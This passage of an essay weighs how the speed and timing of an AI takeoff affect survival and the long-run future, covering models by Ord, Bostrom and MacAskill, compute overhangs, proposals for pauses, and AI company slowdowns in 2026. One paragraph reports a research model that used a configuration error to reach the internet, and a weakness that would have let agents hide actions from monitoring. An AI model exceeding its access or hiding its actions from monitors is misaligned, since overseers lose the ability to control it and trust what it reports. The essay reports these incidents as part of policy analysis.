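| Speed-up, end comes sooner too | v(kt) | −v̄(1 − 1/k)τ | 1% faster | −1% |
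| Gain | v(t) + g | gτ | 1 unit a year | +1% |
| Enhancement | m × v(t) | (m − 1)v̄τ | 1% better | +1% |

An advancement skips the next δ years of history. If something outside human control sets the end date, such as the death of the sun, civilisation gets δ extra years at the end, and these are probably much better than the years it skipped. But if civilisation ends because of something it does, the end may also come δ years sooner, and then nothing replaces the skipped years. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) gives the example of a technology that inevitably destroys civilisation soon after its discovery, in which case faster progress would only bring that discovery forward.

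Raising the chance of survival works like an enhancement, because it multiplies the expected value of everything that follows. Going from 80 to 81 per cent multiplies that value by 81/80, a gain of 1.25 per cent. In the four-factor model, a rise in either C or S with the other unchanged is also an enhancement. Ord uses "diminution" for the opposite, a permanent loss of the same proportion of value every year.

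### Where a fast takeoff fits

A fast takeoff squeezes thirty years into one month, after which history continues at the pace it would have had anyway. In Ord's terms, this is an advancement of almost thirty years, combined with whatever the takeoff does to the value of all the later years. It is not a speed-up, which would make all of later history run faster.

If it multiplies that value by m, the new curve is roughly m × v(t + 30). In the million-year example, the thirty-year advancement is worth 0.003 per cent of the total, so a permanent loss of about 0.003 per cent would cancel it. If civilisation lasted a billion years with the same values per year, a loss a thousand times smaller would be enough. Even a small lasting change in how good the future is therefore matters far more than arriving thirty years early. If a fast takeoff improved the future, for example by ending a ruinous competition,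 nearly all of its value would likewise come from that improvement rather than from the years saved.

The saved years can matter much more if each of them is dangerous. Suppose that every year before superintelligence carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that ends civilisation, regardless of what happens with AI, and that superintelligence then removes this risk. A one-month takeoff avoids thirty years of the risk, or about 3 per cent in total. In the model, this effect belongs in P. Ord similarly argues that an advancement can be good even if it brings most risks forward, provided it skips the risk in the years it jumps over.

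A thirty-year head start would be very valuable in one kind of future, where value per year grows exponentially until a fixed end date. At 2 per cent growth a year, reaching every stage thirty years sooner makes every later year about 1.8 times as good, which would more than make up for a ceiling of 0.5 instead of 0.6. But Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially over very long periods. After 10,000 years at 2 per cent, value per year would have multiplied by about 10⁸⁶, more than the number of atoms anyone could ever reach.

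He suggests that a civilisation spreading through space might instead grow with the cube of time, as the volume of an expanding sphere does. A million years into such an expansion, a thirty-year head start would make each year only about 0.009 per cent better.

A real takeoff also wouldn't advance everything together. It might advance computer science by decades in a month while courts, schools and moral understanding stayed where they were. Forethought calls a change in the relative pace of different fields "differential progress", and treats it as a separate intervention from advancing everything at once. Differential progress can be much better or much worse than uniform progress. If advancing everything by a year would be bad, but advancing moral understanding would be good, then advancing everything except moral understanding would probably be even worse. An abrupt transition could easily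 do that, unless AI improved moral and political thinking as quickly as it improved technology.

Ord counts a change as an enhancement only if it would never have happened otherwise, and many apparent enhancements fail this test. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only brought forward something that was going to happen anyway. Suppose a slow takeoff leads people to treat digital minds well from the start, while after a fast one they would take another three centuries to do so. The slow takeoff then prevents a great deal of suffering during those centuries, but it would make the rest of the future better only if the fast takeoff would have made the mistreatment permanent. Ord thinks changes are most likely to pass the test when values are about to become locked in.

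### What does delay cost?

The calculations so far have kept the physical ceiling fixed, but it falls while people wait. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives might be lost to this delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. The paper estimates that computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, while a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ digital minds at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second.

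Bostrom estimated that even without digital minds, assuming ten billion people around each star, more than ten trillion lives would be lost per second of delay. A ten-year delay would mean about 10³⁷ fewer lives if digital minds are included and 10²² fewer if they are not.

Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who wants to maximize total wellbeing should put safety first, even though these figures seem to favor speed overwhelmingly, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay that people could realistically cause would last only years or decades. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His definition of existential catastrophe would also include a large enough fall in the ceiling. The "astronomical waste" in Bostrom's title refers to the value lost through delay, though many later writers use the term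 for the loss of the future itself, as the forum wiki entry *astronomical waste* points out.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how much of the universe moves out of reach each year. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so some galaxies are already too far away for anything leaving Earth to catch, even at the speed of light. The limit, which encloses the 20 billion or so galaxies that civilisation could still affect, is now about 16.5 billion light years away. An earlier paper, *A Map of the Universe*, put the limit in nearly the same place. It found that we can never reach galaxies with a redshift above 1.69, where Ord's figure is 1.8. (Redshift measures how much the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light.)

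On a map that expands with space, the limit moves inwards by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so each year we lose about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of the volume, or about three galaxies. This is close to Ord's figure of one part in 5 billion.

A ten-year delay would therefore put about thirty galaxies out of reach, or one part in 500 million. If value is proportional to resources, M falls from 1 to 0.999999998, and P × C × S has to rise by the same proportion to compensate. The next table shows how much survival would have to improve if it started at 80 per cent and nothing else changed. The figures for a million years or more use Ord's estimates of the galaxies lost.

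| Delay | Reachable galaxies lost | Survival needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.0000002% | 80.00000016% |
| 30 years | 0.0000006% | 80.00000048% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 80.016% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 80.16% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 81.6% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 100% |
| 10 billion years | 80% | impossible |

If a thirty-year takeoff improved only the attainable ceiling, raising it from 0.5 to 0.500000003 would be enough to offset the loss of roughly ninety galaxies. Ord finds that the proportions are much the same for spacecraft travelling at 2 to 100 per cent of the speed of light. Faster ships could also make up for a delay. Doubling their top speed would let people reach eight times as much space, so increasing it by less than one part in a billion would offset a ten-year wait.

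Delay also reduces the time available. If civilisation lasts until a fixed date a billion years from now, starting ten years late loses one part in 100 million of that time, five times the loss from the missing galaxies. Together, the two losses come to about one part in 80 million. If civilisation lasts only a million years, the lost time is one part in 100,000, and the distant galaxies make no difference because nobody could reach them in that time.

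Even this may overstate the loss to a patient civilisation. Stars radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass over their lifetimes, while dropping matter into black holes could turn 5.7 per cent of it into light. If people could get energy this way, the starlight they missed during the delay would be a tiny fraction of their supply, so they might have almost as much energy to use, though less time to use it.

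All of this assumes that dark energy, the unknown form of energy behind the universe's accelerating expansion, has a constant density, as the standard model of cosmology holds. If the acceleration instead stopped for good, there might be no limit on which galaxies people could eventually reach, and they would lose less by waiting. If dark energy grew stronger over time, the expansion could eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart, and people would have less time to use what they had. Ord reports that measurements fitted the standard model to within about 10 per cent but hadn't ruled out the alternatives.

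In practice, the galaxies lost to a ten-year or thirty-year delay won't settle which takeoff is better, because nobody can estimate the chance of survival or the attainable ceiling to eight decimal places. A slower takeoff is worth that loss if it makes survival even slightly more likely, or the surviving future slightly better, and has no other drawback. If it makes either slightly worse, that harm is greater than the loss of the galaxies. This comparison leaves out the people alive today, many of whom would die during a thirty-year delay.

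## Which takeoff path should be preferred?

Choosing a takeoff path means choosing when takeoff starts, how fast AI improves at each stage, and whether it stops anywhere. Two ten-year takeoffs can start and end at the same levels of ability and still be very different to live through. In one, AI stays a little above human level for nine years, while people can still more or less understand it, and becomes superintelligent in the tenth. In the other, people have only a few months with systems they can more or less understand, because AI goes far beyond human level in the first year and improves slowly after that.

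People can push towards some takeoff paths and away from others, but nobody can pick one outright. Part of the speed depends on the technology, and many companies and governments influence the rest.

### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks which launch date would be best for people alive today. He takes a person-affecting view and leaves the interests of possible future people for later work. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because an aligned superintelligence could probably cure most of the diseases that now kill people.

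His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, when x is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

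People could also wait for safety research to reduce the risk of disaster. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before launch (1/40), m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of disaster. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch once the risk of disaster has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Until then, another year of safety research saves more expected years of life than people lose by waiting. The table applies his formula to four rates of progress.

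| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays make sense when safety work helps a moderate amount. When it hardly helps, there is little reason to wait, and when it helps a great deal, people don't need to wait long.

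Other assumptions change the best launch date by a few years. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If people care 3 per cent less about each successive year, the delay rises to 11.3 years, because they care less about the extra centuries they hope to gain. If life after launch is also twice as good as life now, the delay drops to 6.7 years. Even if life after launch is a thousand times better, the best delay is still 3.6 years, because people would lose that life if the launch failed.

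These calculations assume that someone could launch superintelligence today. In a later model, Bostrom separates the time before a launchable system exists from any pause afterwards. He expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers get such a system, because they can study it and use it in their work. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, and then slower for several years. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at this stage lasts months or a few years, and it is often worth speeding up development to reach the stage sooner. He also models repeated safety tests, and in this model people do better if they launch when the tests go well and wait when they go badly than if they fix the date in advance.

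Bostrom sums up this path as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the models don't by themselves support any particular policy, because real attempts to slow AI could go wrong in many ways.

### What the calculation leaves out

Someone who cared only about the long-run future would wait much longer to launch AI than Bostrom's model implies. Suppose the only downside of waiting is a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of some other catastrophe that ends civilisation. If the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about 38 years, when that risk is 0.9 per cent. In Bostrom's model, the launch comes after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19 per cent. Waiting 38 years would also put some distant galaxies out of reach, but far too few to affect the answer.

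The model also counts some terrible futures as successes. Bostrom's risk figure is the chance that AI kills everyone, and he notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not. So if an AI with worthless goals took over the rest of the universe but left people on Earth to live healthy lives of 1,400 years, the launch would count as a success, even though the takeover would rule out nearly all the best futures.

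In his models, a successful launch leads to equally good lives whatever its date, so they can't show whether a slower path would raise the ceiling. With that effect added, present people should be willing to wait up to about 7.5 years if waiting made life after a safe launch 20 per cent better. A thirty-year wait would be worthwhile only if later life were more than twice as good, because over half of present people would die first. But a higher ceiling might not improve their own lives much, because most of the gain could go to people living around other stars millions of years from now.

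In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and measures people's interests mostly by the length and quality of their own lives. He thinks hardly anyone would accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He calls the restriction to a person-affecting view a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions while policymakers act on them.

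Critics in an online discussion of the paper similarly argued that people want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense, and that a count of healthy years leaves out most of this. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view, so it is worth finding out what follows from it. He also argued that governments act much more as if they were trying to benefit their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. He said that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one.

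Another critic pointed out that a small group might use aligned AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. The simple model can't represent this, because its worst outcome has a value of zero. The acceptable risk may therefore be much lower than 97 per cent, even for present people.

Bostrom clearly explains what present people lose by waiting. Häggström is right that his explanation can't settle what humanity should do, and Bostrom doesn't say that it does.

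### Would a later takeoff lead to a better future?

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, estimates how the date of takeoff affects the value of the future if AI doesn't take over. They compare worlds in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They assume that nearly all the expected value comes from near-best futures, which require civilisation to avoid every failure in the table. Each probability assumes success in the rows above it. Taylor's estimate comes first, then MacAskill's.

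| Chance of success | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with power have good starting values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| No major failure to reflect or to bargain | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
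| Resulting value | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

The 2035 future is worth 29 per cent more than the 2027 one on Taylor's figures and 54 per cent more on MacAskill's. It is worth 93 and 58 per cent more than the 2045 one. (Taylor's probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which would reduce her 93 per cent to about 75.)

Taylor's reasoning about concentrated power mixes the effects of speed and date, because she expects later takeoffs to be slower and the world to be better prepared for them. If the United States dominates, she thinks the risk of a coup there is 22 per cent in the 2027 case, 10 per cent in 2035 and 7 per cent in 2045. But the chance that China gets a decisive lead rises from 10 to 30 to 50 per cent over the same dates, and she thinks such a lead would result in extreme concentration of power about half the time. If each country's chance of a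 decisive lead stayed at its 2027 level and only the coup risk changed, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration would rise from 76 per cent in 2027 to 86.5 in 2035 and 89 in 2045. So on her numbers, slower takeoff and better preparation help, but by 2045 China's greater chance of a decisive lead has cancelled the benefit.

MacAskill and Taylor describe many of these estimates as "illegible guesses" and say that, on a different day, they could easily have rated short timelines highest. They also leave out the chance that civilisation would reach a near-best future after avoiding all these failures, because they have no strong view on how it varies with the date. If that chance is at least about 2 per cent, the probability of a near-best future stays above the one-in-a-thousand threshold at all three dates, so the date would affect the expected share but not the ceiling.

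The model also leaves out AI takeover, which they think is less likely on longer timelines. MacAskill's values for 2027 and 2045 are almost equal, so even a small improvement in survival would make 2045 better.

### Could a delay make takeoff faster?

MacAskill and Taylor expect later takeoffs to be slower partly because, if AI is hard to improve, human-level AI will arrive late and further progress will be slow too. But a ten-year ban would delay AI without making it harder to improve. So even if late takeoffs tend to be slow, governments can't necessarily slow takeoff by delaying it.

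A delay might make takeoff faster. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning behind OpenAI's early strategy, without fully endorsing it. The argument is that if companies build AGI soon, less spare computing power will be available for a sudden jump, and fewer companies will need to coordinate. Time during takeoff may also be more useful than time before it, for much the same reasons that Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave. One reader guessed that a pause might add six months now but take away three later. If each later month is ten times as useful for safety, as another reader suggested, the pause would gain six months but lose the equivalent of 30.

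Unused resources that allow a sudden jump are called an overhang. One could build up if governments banned larger training runs for five years. At the growth rates in Genewein and colleagues' report, developers could increase effective compute about eightfold when the ban ended if only computing power per dollar had kept improving. The jump could be about 740-fold if their budgets had also kept growing, and about 180,000-fold if algorithms had kept improving too.

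*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* explores how a pause could affect the speed of takeoff. In the model, takeoff begins when investment, hardware and software together reach a fixed level of capability. If people pause software research while investment and hardware keep growing, more of the easy software improvements remain when takeoff begins, and many AI researchers are available to find them. Tripling the early growth of investment, which has a similar effect, roughly doubles the peak speed of takeoff. The author calls the numbers illustrative and warns that the post may be wrong in important ways.

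An overhang is a good reason to plan how a pause will end. If the effective compute used in training runs could grow at most tenfold a year, a 180,000-fold backlog would take a little over five years to use up. This limit would be difficult to enforce because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect a better algorithm.

### Ways to slow down

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests ways to slow several parts of an intelligence explosion. The software part is the hardest to slow, because it needs no new factories and leaves few visible signs. A country with a long lead could use some of it to slow down. It could choose not to pool all its companies' computing power, since pooling would give the largest training runs about three times as much. It could also require people to keep making some research decisions, which would limit how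 much AI could speed up research.

Ordinary regulation might help too. Governments could require safety tests for any AI used in AI research, or require companies to pay AI systems for their work. But a country that did this alone would mostly slow down its own companies.

Faster technology and industry would be easier to control, at least early on, because governments can see factories and power stations. Countries could agree to limit how many chips or power stations they build each year. They could also require people to supervise robots, which would delay a fully automated economy.

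An agreement not to claim resources in space would limit industrial growth much more. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so the agreement would rule out about thirty doublings of energy use, or thirty years of growth if energy use doubled every year. This is probably the most useful limit for protecting the ceiling, because it would also postpone the decision about who owns everything beyond Earth.

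Forethought published another of MacAskill's proposals in January 2026, for a global convention at the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when the explosion had begun. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month at that point. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused and let others verify the pause.

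The delegates would draft treaties on ten areas, including further AI development, new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital beings and the protection of democracy once human labour is obsolete. They would have about three days for each area. MacAskill expects countries to do much of the work beforehand, and they could extend the pause if they needed longer. The delegates would arrive too late in a takeoff of days, but he thinks the plan suits a takeoff that lasts from a few months to a few years, which he considers most likely.

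Countries could also slow some kinds of AI more than others. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* recommends that an international project hold back dangerous abilities, such as those of a superintelligence that can act widely in the world, and speed up helpful ones. This might mean developing AI that can check treaties before AI that can win wars.

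### Why slowing down is hard

MacAskill describes the central difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma. Both the United States and China might prefer a slow takeoff, but each could gain by going fast while the other kept its promise to go slowly. He thinks political leaders would have good reason to cooperate, since an economy that doubled every six months could easily remove them from power. Each country would also probably find out if the other sped up, and could then respond.

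Countries that agree to restrict AI would have to detect cheating quickly. If unrestricted AI doubles in capability every month, a country that cheats for two weeks ends up with AI about 1.4 times as capable as when it started. If nobody notices for six months, its AI becomes 64 times as capable, and it may then be too late for the others to respond.

The United States might not need an agreement for a short slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American progress. If American companies delayed new releases, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on research or computing power would shrink the American lead, but ChinaTalk thinks American companies would probably stay ahead.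 A one-month convention therefore looks possible without an agreement, and a pause of several months might be too, but a thirty-year slowdown would last far longer than the American lead.

Slowing down within a lead also requires someone to have a lead, which could leave that country or company in control of everything that follows. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar warn in a Forethought note that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tries to balance the need for a lead against this risk of concentrated power. MacAskill would give one project a short monopoly so that it could pause for a few months at a time, but he favours a coalition of democracies and wouldn't let any single country control superintelligence.

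Bostrom worries that governments would exempt military AI from a pause, so that AI development would continue with less public oversight, or that the powers needed to enforce a worldwide ban would lead to totalitarian rule. Like the long reflection, a pause could also become permanent, which would limit how good the future can be if the best futures require superintelligence.

### What AI companies did in 2026

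In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories wanted the means to carry out a slowdown, though they didn't yet ask for one.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development. This followed an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Agreeing on rules may bring legal risks, and lawyers such as Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, have begun to advise companies on these risks.

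OpenAI paused training its most capable models that month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it tightened its security and had teams of AI agents try to break out so that it could fix the flaws they found. Separately, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its product safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. A foreign inspector could easily miss a secret project if a company can miss what its own systems are doing.

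At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted stronger safeguards and better alignment with human values, and that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security. Smaller research projects continued, so the company didn't lose the full six weeks of progress. Amodei also called for federal law, because he thinks voluntary measures can't bind every company.

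OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to agree on a measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. They would not train models past a chosen score until they could monitor them well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports scores of 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. Standard perplexity can't be less than 1, so these scores presumably use a related measure. Pachocki admits that the measure doesn't directly measure performance on the tasks people care about, and better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its score. He hasn't named a first limit, and the companies had no binding agreement in late November. A few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI's leaders also proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

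These events show that companies can stop expensive training for weeks, even during intense competition, but they are weak evidence that anyone could stretch a takeoff over decades. Adding thirty years would take about 260 six-week delays, and each would probably be harder to arrange if competitors kept going.

The companies' stated reasons are mostly about avoiding catastrophe. The July statement warns that AI might advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and calls for time to improve security and oversight. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Amodei's September essay was about AI abilities outrunning safeguards and governance. The tests he proposed in November would focus on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Better alignment with human values could also improve the long-run future, but none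 of these reasons is about keeping the best futures open. A company that slows down for safety may therefore speed up again as soon as its systems seem safe, even if nobody has settled who should control them.

### Where safety and the ceiling pull apart

Some measures would help both to avoid catastrophe and to keep a very good long-run future possible. A pause after AI reached roughly human level, but before it went far beyond, would help researchers make it safe. It would also give everyone else experience with AI that they couldn't get from an earlier delay. So the best path is probably to reach human-level AI without a reckless race and then slow down sharply. This path should also leave no large overhang, and people should agree before takeoff to postpone permanent claims on space.

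Safety and good long-term decisions may require pauses of different lengths. For safety alone, people could resume development once safety tests went well and further research brought little benefit, perhaps after a few months. Those tests wouldn't show whether digital minds deserve rights or who should own other galaxies, and legislatures and voters might need several more years to learn enough about such questions. Launching superintelligence first and agreeing to postpone the permanent decisions would let sick people get treatment sooner, but this works only if nobody can use superintelligence to break the agreement.

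Far fewer people alive today would die during a long pause if doctors could treat ageing first. In Bostrom's model, about 53 per cent of them would die during a thirty-year wait at present death rates, compared with about 2 per cent if everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Medical AI that stops well short of superintelligence could therefore ease much of the conflict between the interests of present people and the long-run future. Bostrom thinks such treatments would justify longer delays, but he doubts they would reach most of the world quickly. A long pause would also have to prevent competition that could wear away people's values.

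The hardest conflict is over who should lead. A single cautious leader may be safest in the short run, because it can slow down without fear of being overtaken, but it could also lock in a future that suits itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single leader makes survival 90 per cent likely but gives survivors only a 0.05 per cent chance of a near-best future, while a coalition makes survival 80 per cent likely and gives survivors a 10 per cent chance. People who care only about surviving the transition should choose the single leader. But the overall chance of a near-best future is 0.045 per cent with the single leader and 8 per cent with the coalition, so anyone who cares mainly about the long run should choose the coalition, despite the greater risk that everyone dies.
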